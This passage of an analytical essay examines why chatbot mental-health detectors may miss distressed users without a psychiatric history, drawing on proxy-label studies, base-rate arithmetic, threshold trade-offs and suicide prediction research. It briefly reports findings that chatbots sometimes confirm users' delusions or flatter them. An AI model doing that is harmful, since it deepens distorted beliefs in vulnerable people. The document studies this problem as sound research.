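*Label shift* means that a condition becomes more or less common, while the people who have it write as before. Suppose 60% of people in distress and 10% of everyone else mention that they can't sleep. In a training set where half the people are in distress, someone who mentions it has an 86% chance of being in distress. In live traffic where one person in 1,000 is in distress, the chance is 0.6%. A detector trained on that set will greatly overestimate the chance of distress in live traffic.

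In *concept shift*, the same words mean something different in a new setting. On a depression forum, "I finally feel wonderful" usually means the writer is recovering. When Joan types it after sleeping two hours a night for a week, it is a warning sign. A model trained on the forum would treat her message as evidence of health.

Only some of these shifts can produce the suspected gap in sensitivity between people with and without a known history. Label shift alone can't, because if people in trouble write the same way in both groups, a detector with a fixed threshold catches the same share of them in each. A company might, however, raise the threshold to cut false alarms. With a fixed threshold, the gap appears only if people in trouble who have no history write differently from those who have one, or if their words mean something different.

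### From self-reports to patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested how models trained on proxy labels perform on real patients. They used three kinds of proxy label for schizophrenia, all taken from earlier research. The first group was 861 people who followed the Twitter account of a schizophrenia support organisation. The second was 412 people who had tweeted that they had the diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read such tweets along with the ten posts before and after each one, and judged 153 people's reports to be genuine. For comparison, the team matched each group with Twitter users who had never mentioned schizophrenia.

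They also recruited 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 55 healthy people, who all shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. The team trained a fourth model on 80% of this group and held out 20 patients and 9 healthy people to test all four models. The models were simple by current standards, using counts of common words and phrases and psychological word categories.

The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

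| Model trained on | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the patient test | Patients caught, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reported diagnoses | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-reports judged genuine by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that performed best on its own data performed worst on patients, and tended to rate them as less likely to have schizophrenia than healthy participants. It had learned that words such as "mental health", "illness" and "stigma" indicate schizophrenia, and that swearing indicates health. These patterns fit people who follow a support organisation, but real patients swore and rarely discussed stigma. The model flagged a healthy participant who had written that she was "mentally ill", apparently as a joke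 about her phone settings. The model trained on psychiatrist-approved reports missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy models had learned the language of people who were disclosing schizophrenia and looking for support.

The last two columns of the table complicate this as evidence about misses. The model trained on psychiatrist-approved reports caught one more patient than the model trained on patients, but only by flagging almost everyone. Its AUC of 0.51 shows that it couldn't tell the two groups apart. A company that raised the model's threshold to stop the false alarms would miss most of the patients. So whether bad labels lead to false alarms or misses depends on the threshold.

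The test was also very small, with only 20 patients and 9 healthy people, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.51 runs from about 0.28 to 0.74. More importantly, the training and test data came from different platforms as well as different people. The proxy models were trained on Twitter data, while 99% of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook. The team argued that the platforms were equivalent because the language was similar, with a score of 0.98 out of 1 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people. But the self-report data also scored 0.98 for similarity to the patient data on a closely related measure, and the model trained on them still failed, so similarity scores of this kind evidently can't establish that a model will transfer.

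In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (2020), Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze found that a change of platform alone can substantially reduce a classifier's performance. They trained depression classifiers on one social media platform and tested them on another. Part of the failure that Ernala and colleagues observed may therefore have come from the move to Facebook. Harrigian and colleagues also found confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate how well their classifiers work. For example, if the depressed users in a dataset talk about different subjects from the controls, a classifier can score well by recognising the subject.

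Even without that problem, their study would only partly answer the question about ordinary users, because it tested whether models transfer from people who say they are ill to people doctors have diagnosed, and both groups have a psychiatric history. The closest evidence on how settings differ comes from suicide research, which has compared how many cases tools catch inside and outside psychiatric care.

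Ernala and colleagues recommend training on real patients, but this could make matters worse for Joan. De Choudhury (2025), who worked on the 2019 study, calls for datasets that combine donated posts with clinical information in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*. Such data would be more accurate than tweets about a diagnosis, but they would help detect people like Joan only if the donors included people who became ill without ever having been patients, and if clinicians also assessed the donors who seemed healthy.

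### What later studies add

Both of those studies used older data and techniques, but researchers still find that models learn to recognize group membership, which may not match who is ill. Jin and colleagues trained models to distinguish members of Weibo's disorder communities from controls. The models scored 0.953 on posts from inside the communities, measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. They scored 0.842 on members' posts elsewhere on Weibo, where explicit clinical terms were much rarer. Hiding the explicit terms lowered the scores by less than 0.02.

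So the models were not relying only on the words people use to disclose an illness, which is encouraging. But the team found its controls by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "shopping". The remaining signal could reflect illness or any other difference between people who join a support community and people who post about everyday topics. Jin and colleagues warn that their test predicts membership of a group, not a diagnosis.

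The most direct way to find out whether a detector works in a new population is to test it there. Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026), in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, started with a classifier trained on Reddit sentences that a psychologist had labelled for symptoms of depression. It was very good at identifying which symptom a sentence expressed (macro-F1 of about 0.93). They then applied it to tweets, using a standard language model to filter out irrelevant ones. When they checked a sample by hand, only 9% to 13% of the flagged tweets expressed a symptom.

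Every Reddit sentence in the training set expressed a symptom, so the classifier never learned what an ordinary sentence looks like, and the filter meant to remove ordinary tweets worked badly. The classifier's score on Reddit would not have revealed this problem. The team checked only 150 tweets by hand, all from users who had reported ADHD or autism, and also used those tweets to tune the system. A similar check on people with no known history would also have to include a sample of unflagged conversations, since those are the only place to find harm the classifier missed.

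### Models that transfer well

Some models do still work in a new setting. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, recruited 120 American adults who shared their Facebook posts and text messages and filled in questionnaires. The team then applied models trained on other people's Facebook posts to both kinds of text. Depression estimates from a word-based model correlated with the questionnaire answers at 0.36 for Facebook posts and 0.29 for text messages. For a model based on a neural network's representation of the text, the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.08. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the estimates of stress and life satisfaction also generalized to text messages.

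With 120 people, though, a real loss of accuracy could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.08 runs from about −0.10 to 0.26, so the model may have kept all of its modest accuracy or lost all of it. The participants had also written less by text message, with a median of 3,607 words against 12,800 on Facebook, which would make the estimates less accurate even if the models transferred perfectly.

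This is still evidence against the idea that a new medium always breaks a detector. It is less relevant to Joan because the same 120 people wrote both sets of messages, and the worry about ordinary users concerns a change of people. The labels may also have helped, because they came from questionnaire answers. Someone can fill in a questionnaire without ever having disclosed a diagnosis, so undisclosed cases were less likely to end up among the healthy examples. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022) takes this idea further by building a symptom questionnaire into the model.

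An earlier paper, *Hashtag Healthcare* (Shickel, Heesacker and colleagues, 2017), found that public tweets could help a model judge whether entries in private therapy journals were emotionally positive or negative. The difference between public and private writing was small. But emotional tone is much easier to recognise than illness, and it is misleading for someone like Joan.

### What general-purpose language models change

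A general-purpose language model that follows written instructions was trained on far more than support forums, so it may need few or no labelled examples of distress. Rizwan and colleagues repaired their system largely by adding such a model. They replaced the original filter with a looser one, then used Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, to check whether the writer was describing their own current or recent symptom. They also made the final threshold stricter. Of the tweets the new system flagged, 48% to 59% expressed a symptom, and it caught 64% to 82% of all tweets that did.

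This weakens the link between training examples and missed harm, but the instructions can be selective too. Rizwan and colleagues' instructions listed nine symptoms of depression, which suited their purpose but would not cover Joan. A company can add mania to the list in an afternoon, much faster than it could recruit hundreds of manic patients. But it needs examples again to check whether the new instructions work. If those come from patients and from scenarios written by clinicians, a high score will be weak evidence that the classifier works for people with no history.

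Sehgal and colleagues come closest to testing a detector on a chatbot's ordinary users. They recruited 766 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, without requiring any psychiatric history. The participants donated 187,093 conversations and completed a standard depression questionnaire, on which 195 of them had at least moderate symptoms. The best model, which counted words in psychological categories, reached an AUC of 0.591. It flagged about 280 people, including 95 of the 195 with symptoms (48.7%). Its flags were correct 34.1% of the time, compared with 25% for flagging people at random.

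The training population can't explain this result, because the team trained and tested the model on the same kind of people. Signs of depression in everyday ChatGPT use may be faint. The method probably contributed too. Counting words ignores most of what a sentence means, and the questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, while the chat histories went back much further. A current general-purpose model that read whole conversations might do much better.

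The main results compare people by their current symptoms, regardless of psychiatric history. If researchers also asked such volunteers about past diagnoses and treatment, they could measure a detector's sensitivity separately for people with and without a history. With 195 true cases split evenly between the two groups, and a detector that caught about half of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the earlier invented example (90% versus 40%), but only for depression. A study of mania or psychosis would need far more people because both are much rarer.

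## Why rare events force detectors to miss weak signals

Few chatbot users are psychotic or manic in any given week, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are well. A company can reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss the true cases with the lowest scores. If people with no known history show weaker signals than patients do, they will make up a large share of the missed cases.

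### How often a flag is right

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged person is a true case:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is the share of all users it flags correctly divided by the share it flags at all. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 700 people in every million. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% would catch 560 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,300, or about 9,990 people, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. For explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which OpenAI estimated at 0.15% of weekly users, about 11% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

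In a footnote, OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision and recall, and says useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test with 99% sensitivity and specificity would flag 99 sick people and 9,999 healthy ones in every million.

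A low base rate reduces precision, but it doesn't by itself reduce sensitivity. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) repeats an example from the suicide researcher Craig Bryan, who imagined a scale with 99% sensitivity and specificity. In a group where 20% of people die by suicide, 96% of its flags would be right. In the general American population, where Bryan put the rate at 13 per 100,000, only 1.3% would be. The scale would catch 99 of every 100 true cases in both groups.

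So a company that could tolerate any number of false alarms would never have to miss anyone because of rarity. Cerebral's team was willing to review 20 false alarms to avoid one missed crisis, and the detector in the example above raises only about 18 for each true case. But with a billion weekly users, that rate would produce about 10 million false alarms a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 22,000 full-time reviewers, while the OpenAI team that Pulitzer Center described was tiny.

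The more expensive or intrusive a company's response to a flag, the fewer false alarms it can accept and the higher its threshold is likely to be. Anthropic's classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, which is tolerable when the only result is a banner with helplines. Alerting a novelist's family because of a fictional scene would be much worse. OpenAI warns that even after human review, a trusted-contact notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. When it introduced its safety summaries in May 2026, OpenAI said it wanted ChatGPT to connect warning signs "without overreacting in ordinary conversations".

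### How uncertain the base rate is

Platformer calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users came to 560,000 people at the time, when it had 800 million a week. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. They also depend on how accurate its own detection system is, because the share of users a system flags includes its false alarms:

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate).

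Even if no user were ill, a specificity of 99.93% would produce an estimate of 0.07% from false alarms. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity behind its estimate. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out anyone whose signs the system doesn't recognise, possibly including people like Joan, the invented route planner.

Newer studies have the same problem. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The share that qualified was 0.21% when the criterion was a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when it was any conversation that touched on mental health. On a test sample of 370 conversations, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87%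 and a specificity of 95%, which means it wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that didn't qualify. False alarms at that rate could account for nearly all of the 4.90%.

The true specificity across the whole collection may be better than that. The published accuracy figures imply that the classifier flagged about 14% of the test sample, nearly three times the share it flagged in the whole collection, so the test probably used a looser cut-off or a different mix of conversations. Even the human labels were too imprecise for such rare events. The two reviewers disagreed about 22 of the 370 conversations (6%), more than the share identified under the broad definition.

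*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for instance because the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The 0.076% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.07%, because the study counted conversations instead of users and mainly rated what the chatbot did.

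Their system also missed cases. A small model first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, including a little over 10% of those with moderate or severe problems, so the main model never saw them. More than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a rating that close can still confuse "moderate" with "severe". That matters a lot when fewer than one conversation in 1,000 is severe.

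None of these studies gives a firm replacement for 0.07%, and precision depends heavily on the true base rate. If the rate were ten times higher, 36% of the example detector's flags would be right, and if it were ten times lower, about 0.6% would be.

### What a stricter threshold does

In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate how strong a prediction tool must be when the outcome is rare. They measure strength by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (1 − specificity). Multiplying a person's initial odds of the outcome by this ratio gives their odds after a flag. At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11 for 10% of its flags to be right, 33 for 25% and 99 for 50%. They doubt that suicide prediction can reach such values.

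At a base rate of 0.07%, the same three targets require ratios of about 159, 476 and 1,428. Recognising present distress is easier than predicting a death, so a detector may do better than a suicide risk scale. Cerebral's reported sensitivity of 97.5% and specificity of 97% give a ratio of roughly 32. But even with a detector that accurate, a flag would raise the probability from 0.07% to only about 2%.

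Raising the threshold is the easiest way to get a higher ratio. Suppose a detector scores every user, and each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for people who are well, 2 for cases without a psychiatric history, and 3 for cases with one. Suppose also that 60% of the 700 cases in a million users have no psychiatric history. The scores are invented.

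| Specificity | False alarms | Cases caught with a history (of 280) | Cases caught without a history (of 420) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,965 | 255 (91%) | 268 (64%) | 1% |
| 99% | 9,993 | 210 (75%) | 156 (37%) | 4% |
| 99.94% | 600 | 114 (41%) | 45 (11%) | 21% |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.94% removes 94% of the false alarms, which an overworked review team would see as a great success, but the detector then misses 375 of the 420 people without a history. At 99%, it was twice as likely to catch someone with a history as someone without one. At 99.94%, it is nearly four times as likely. The ratio rises because people without a history have weaker signals, and the higher threshold is so far out in the tail of their scores that few of them exceed it.

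The example assumes that people with no history send weaker signals, which is the point in dispute. If both groups' scores centred on 3, the strictest threshold would catch 41% of each group. Real scores may also not follow a bell curve so far from the centre, so these percentages aren't estimates for any actual detector.

The mix of cases also determines how misleading a test on patients would be. A company that tested the detector only on people with a history, at 99% specificity, would measure a sensitivity of 75%. In use, with 60% of cases having no history, the sensitivity would be

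0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 37% = 52%.

The 60% share is close to the Human Line Project's figure for its own members. With the 11% share from the Vanderbilt records, the sensitivity would be about 71%, so the size of the error depends heavily on the true share, which is unknown.

### When the score includes the base rate

A detector can need stronger evidence to flag low-risk people even if nobody sets a separate threshold for them. Many classifiers estimate a probability, and an accurate estimate depends partly on how common trouble is among similar users. Suppose a detector flags anyone whose probability reaches 10%. If a user has mentioned a stay in a psychiatric hospital and belongs to a group with a 1% risk, the rest of what she writes needs a likelihood ratio of 11, meaning that users in trouble are 11 times as likely as others in the group to write it. For a user from a group with a 0.1% risk,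 the ratio must be 111.

Even if cases in both groups showed equally strong signs, with scores centred on 3 as before, the detector would catch 76% of cases in the higher-risk group and only 47% in the lower-risk group. This is because a single probability cut-off requires stronger evidence in the lower-risk group, where cases are rarer. The same cut-off also catches the most people for a given number of false alarms, so a company could adopt it for good reasons and still miss a disproportionate number of ordinary users.

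The subject of a conversation could have the same effect. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. Joan talks about routes and networks, so her conversations look more like the software group. A detector that had learned these rates would need stronger evidence to flag her conversations than those of someone describing a divorce.

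### Too few cases to learn from

The "double whammy" in Fanshawe and Fazel's title refers partly to sample size. If an outcome affects 1% of people without a certain risk factor, and half of a study's participants have that factor, the study needs more than 5,000 participants to show reliably that the factor doubles the risk. If only a tenth have it, the study needs more than 14,000. A common rule of thumb also requires at least ten cases of the outcome for each factor in a model. Researchers often ignore this rule. Fanshawe and Fazel cite one study that examined 2,978 risk factors with 222 suicide events, and another that used 272 factors with 33 events.

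Suppose a chatbot company had clinicians assess 100,000 randomly chosen users. At OpenAI's rate, they would find about 70 people with signs of psychosis or mania. If 60% of those people had no history, that would give 42 cases, enough by the rule of thumb for a model with four factors. Developers can find cases much faster among patients and on support forums, so rarity is probably one reason they train on at-risk people.

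A company would also need around 96 cases among people with no history to measure a detector's sensitivity in that group to within about ten percentage points. On the same assumptions, clinicians would have to assess about 230,000 random users to find that many cases.

### How a low-risk group can produce most of the cases

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that a large number of people at low risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk, as *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006) recounts. Suppose 5% of a million users have a 1% risk of harm and the other 95% have a 0.1% risk. The high-risk group would produce 500 cases and the low-risk group 950, about two thirds of the total.

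With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, 45% of a detector's flags would be correct among high-risk users, but only 7% among other users. A company could therefore make its alerts far more reliable by monitoring only people known to be at high risk, but it would then catch only 400 of the 1,450 cases, or 28%.

*The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (2022) shows that Rose's pattern doesn't hold for every condition. Whether it holds depends on the size of the high-risk group and how much higher its risk is. If that group is 5% of users, the other 95% will account for most of the cases as long as the group's risk is less than 19 times theirs. If a quarter of users had a psychiatric history, the others would account for most of the cases only if a history raised the risk less than threefold. Nobody has measured how much a history raises the risk of harm from a chatbot. Ordinary users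 could well make up most of the people harmed, but Rose's argument alone is not evidence of that.

Rose wanted to lower everyone's risk a little rather than improve screening. For a chatbot, that might mean making it less flattering to all its users, which wouldn't require identifying Joan. *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* (2014) supports this approach for suicide. In that model, a small reduction in risk across the large healthy population was more effective than reducing risk among the mentally ill, provided it was at least as practicable. Rose also recognized that each person has only a small chance of benefiting from such a measure, while everybody is exposed to its side effects, such as anxiety and the treatment of ordinary life as a medical problem. Screening everyone has similar drawbacks. In the example above, the detector flags about 9,490 low-risk people who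 are well to find 760 who are in trouble.

### Shorter time windows

A suicide prediction for the coming week is far more likely to be a false alarm than one for the coming year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, combining published suicide rates with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79% from an earlier meta-analysis.

| Time window | Base rate of suicide | False alarms per correct prediction |
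|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48% | about 77 |
| 3 months | 0.28% | about 135 |
| 1 month | 0.17% | about 220 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | about 660 |
| 1 day | 0.008% | about 4,600 |

The model assumes that the assessment is equally accurate over every period. The ratio worsens over shorter periods because a patient who will die in three months is still alive after a week, so counts as a false alarm in a one-week prediction. The one-day figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since nobody has measured a daily rate and the team used the rate for the first week instead. The accuracy figures come from studies that followed patients for an average of 63 months, so an assessment that picked up short-lived warning signs might do better over a week than the table suggests.

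A shorter time window lowers the base rate of events this way, but it lowers the base rate of lasting states much less. If Joan is manic for three weeks, she is a true case on every day of those weeks. A company looking for people who are already ill can therefore work with a base rate like OpenAI's weekly 0.07%, but catching an illness in the week it begins is much harder. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, about five in a million will start one in any given week. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would raise roughly 2,600 false alarms for each of these cases it caught.

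Scoring single messages rather than users also lowers the base rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.07% of users. At the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than 1% of flagged messages would be true cases.

Frequent checks make the problem worse because each message is another chance for a false alarm. If the detector had a specificity of 99% per message and its errors were independent, someone who is well and sends 50 messages a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a specificity of about 99.98% per message. In practice the errors cluster, since a crime writer who sets off the detector on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday, so it flags fewer different people. A company that acts on single messages still needs a very strict threshold, and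 Joan could write dozens of slightly odd messages in her fourth week without any of them reaching it.

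## What suicide research shows about missed cases

Comparing suicide studies of psychiatric patients with studies of people outside psychiatric care gives some idea of whether a warning sign works as well for ordinary people as it does for patients. One obvious sign, the expression of suicidal thoughts, misses more cases among ordinary people. Among psychiatric patients who died by suicide, 46% had expressed such thoughts at an earlier assessment, compared with 22% of people who died by suicide in other settings.

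### Suicidal thoughts as a test for suicide

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering nearly 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Each study recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The researchers could therefore treat expressing suicidal thoughts as a test, and count people who died by suicide without having expressed any as missed cases.

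| | Psychiatric patients (58 studies) | Other settings (13 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46% | 22% |
| Specificity | 81% | 96% |
| Odds ratio | 3.23 | 3.86 |
| Positive predictive value (cohort studies only) | 3.9% | 0.3% |

The *odds ratio* measures the strength of the link between suicidal thoughts and suicide. It is the odds of having expressed such thoughts among people who died by suicide, divided by the odds among people who didn't. A value of 1 would mean no link.

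McHugh and colleagues found that the test missed 78 of every 100 people who died by suicide outside psychiatric care, compared with 54 of every 100 among psychiatric patients. The gap remained when they left out two huge studies that contained over 90% of all participants. They had expected the test to work better outside psychiatric care, where people have fewer other problems that might obscure the link.

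The exact percentages are much less certain than the direction. Sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97% across the studies, and only 13 of them took place outside psychiatric care. The article gives the 22% figure a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 53%, but the 53% is probably a misprint for 35%, which is roughly what the usual method would produce.

The table also compares settings, which are only a rough guide to psychiatric history. The review accepted studies of primary care patients, soldiers, prisoners and the general population, and many of these people could have had psychiatric treatment in the past. If they did, each column mixes people with and without a history, and the difference between those two groups might be larger than the table shows.

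### The spectrum effect

Doctors have seen this pattern with many other tests. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. This spectrum effect probably also explains much of the change in specificity between Cerebral's two tests.

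This happens because most conditions are a matter of degree and every test makes errors. Doctors can diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre. A measurement error of 0.5 won't change the diagnosis for someone with a true value of 12, but it may for someone at 7.2. A hospital clinic sees many people with very high values. In the general population, a larger share of the people with diabetes are just over the line, so the same error causes more misses. Most healthy people there are well below the line, so false alarms are rarer.

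Joan, the invented route planner, spends most of her month close to such a cut-off. Even in her fourth week, she may be much closer to it than a patient in a labelled crisis message, on whatever scale the detector has learned. A test on such messages would therefore overestimate how often the detector catches people like her.

The spectrum effect isn't universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, about a third of which found a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and the test's sensitivity or specificity. So the effect is a good reason to test a detector on ordinary users, but a company can't use it to predict how large the loss will be.

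### A weaker link or a stricter count

Despite the low sensitivity outside psychiatric care, suicidal thoughts seem to be about as strong a sign of danger there as in psychiatric care. If the link were weaker, the odds ratio should be lower, but it was slightly higher, and the difference was well within what chance would produce.

The gap could come instead from how readily people are counted as positive. The definition of the odds ratio gives

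odds of a positive among those who died = odds ratio × odds of a positive among those who did not.

Of the psychiatric patients who didn't die by suicide, 19% had expressed suicidal thoughts, or odds of 0.235. If the same share had done so in other settings, instead of only 4%, the odds ratio of 3.86 would give odds of 0.91 among those who died, or a sensitivity of about 48%. This is slightly above the 46% among psychiatric patients, so on these figures a difference in counting could explain the whole gap in sensitivity.

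This calculation is only a rough guide, because McHugh and colleagues pooled each measure separately, so the results aren't fully consistent. In psychiatric care, a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 81% imply an odds ratio of 3.6, near the pooled 3.23. Outside it, a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 96% imply 6.8, far above the pooled 3.86. Neither 6.8 nor 3.86 indicates a weaker link outside psychiatric care.

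Another of the team's results supports this reading. When they analysed several factors together, only the share of participants with suicidal thoughts was independently linked to sensitivity, and their model explained 58% of the variation between studies. Being in a psychiatric setting made no clear additional difference. The team points out that part of the link is automatic, because a study that counted almost everyone as suicidal would catch almost every death.

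Outside psychiatric care, fewer people might be recorded as having suicidal thoughts because they have them less often, are less willing to admit them, or meet staff who don't ask or don't write down the answer. Most of the studies didn't make clear how they defined or established suicidal thoughts, so we can't tell from them which of these explanations apply.

Only some of these would affect a chatbot detector. It applies the same rule to every message, so it can't be less thorough with ordinary users the way a busy family doctor might be. But if people outside psychiatric care write less openly about their distress, a fixed threshold will still miss more of them.

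Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, instead attribute the figures to the different proportions of cases and controls in the two settings. This difference explains why so few positive predictions were correct outside psychiatric care, but it doesn't directly explain the missed cases, because a low base rate doesn't by itself reduce sensitivity.

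The balance can, however, affect sensitivity through the way a model learns. Kitchen and colleagues showed this with the health records of about 1.65 million people in Maryland, 1,944 of whom had died by suicide. They trained the same type of model on different mixtures of people and tested it each time on a realistic mixture. The model flagged anyone whose estimated probability of suicide was above 50%. These are the results for hospital discharge records:

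| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who died for each living person | 0.897 | 79.1% | 1.4% |
| One person who died for every 436 people | 0.913 | 14.0% | 70.8% |

The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, hardly changed. Yet the share of deaths the model missed rose from 21% to 86%, because its predicted probabilities reflected how rare suicide is and seldom exceeded 50%. The share of flags that were correct is remarkably high for suicide prediction, possibly because the team compared the period before a death with random periods in the lives of people who survived. The rise in missed deaths still shows that a model can miss most cases even when it ranks people by risk about as well as before.

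### Deaths among patients judged to be at low risk

Even among psychiatric patients, efforts to predict suicide have missed about half the deaths. Alex Pokorny's *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients. Report of a prospective study* (1983) followed 4,800 consecutive patients admitted to the psychiatric service of a US veterans' hospital. Staff rated them on a wide range of measures, including most of those earlier research had linked to suicide.

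*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that Pokorny classed 803 of the patients as high-risk. Over the next five years, 30 of them (3.7%) died by suicide, as did 37 (0.9%) of the other 3,997. The high-risk patients were about four times as likely to die by suicide, but most of the suicides were among the low-risk patients because there were about five times as many of them.

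Pokorny's method had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 84%. Although he used many measures, these figures are almost the same as the pooled ones for suicidal thoughts as a single predictor among psychiatric patients. He thought some misses were inevitable, because patients hide their plans and their circumstances change. He was more troubled by the false alarms, which made up 96.3% of his high-risk group. He wrote that he could have tolerated missing half the suicides if the test had produced no false alarms.

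Later researchers had similar trouble. Goldstein and colleagues followed 1,906 patients with mood disorders, and their model classed none of the 46 who died by suicide as high-risk. The US Army then used machine learning on detailed personnel records to predict suicides in the year after soldiers left psychiatric hospitals. The 5% of soldiers with the highest predicted risk accounted for slightly more than half of the suicides, but only 1.3% of this group died by suicide. Nielssen and colleagues concluded that mental health services should stop allocating care by predicted risk and give all patients adequate care.

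Everyone in these three studies was a psychiatric patient, so doctors knew the histories of the people the predictions missed. Therefore, even if a detector missed half of the cases among chatbot users with no known history, that alone would not show that it works less well for them than for patients.

### How clear cases flatter a test

Some recent machine-learning studies report far fewer misses, but much of the improvement seems to come from how researchers chose the people to test. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies totalling 35 million records. Some were *cohort studies*, which take a whole group of people and see who later comes to harm. Others were *case-control studies*, which select people who have already come to harm and compare them with people who haven't.

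| Outcome and design | Estimates | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% |
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% |

For self-harm treated in hospital, the models missed 18% of cases in case-control studies and 54% in cohort studies. The models also raised more false alarms in the case-control studies, so a looser threshold probably explains some of the difference. It can't explain why AUC was also higher in those studies, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

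A case-control study can make a test's flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use, because the study's designers decide how common cases are. Many choose a sample in which half the people are cases. Cansel's 2023 study, one of those in the review, compared people who had come to a Turkish emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy controls. Cases made up 45% of the sample, and 83.5% of the model's flags were right. Spittal and colleagues put the yearly rate of self-harm in the general population at 1.5%. If the model were just as good at telling cases from non-cases there, fewer than 9% of its flags would be right.

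Correcting for the base rate in this way doesn't solve the other problem, that the people in the study are unusually easy to tell apart. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of an imaginary pregnancy test. The test would look excellent at an antenatal clinic, because nearly everyone there is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who almost certainly isn't. In the wider community, some women would be in the first days of pregnancy, and the test would miss more of them.

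They also simulated a medical test in two populations where 20% of people had the disease. In the first, the underlying measurement varied smoothly, with many people near the cut-off. In the second, sick and healthy people formed separate clusters, as they might if researchers recruited the sick from a hospital and the healthy from the community. The test missed 15% of cases in the first population and 2% in the second (sensitivities of 85% and 98%).

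*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) examined 487 evaluations of medical tests. Evaluations that compared severe cases with healthy people produced diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high as the others did. But the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the true effect could be much smaller, or there could be none.

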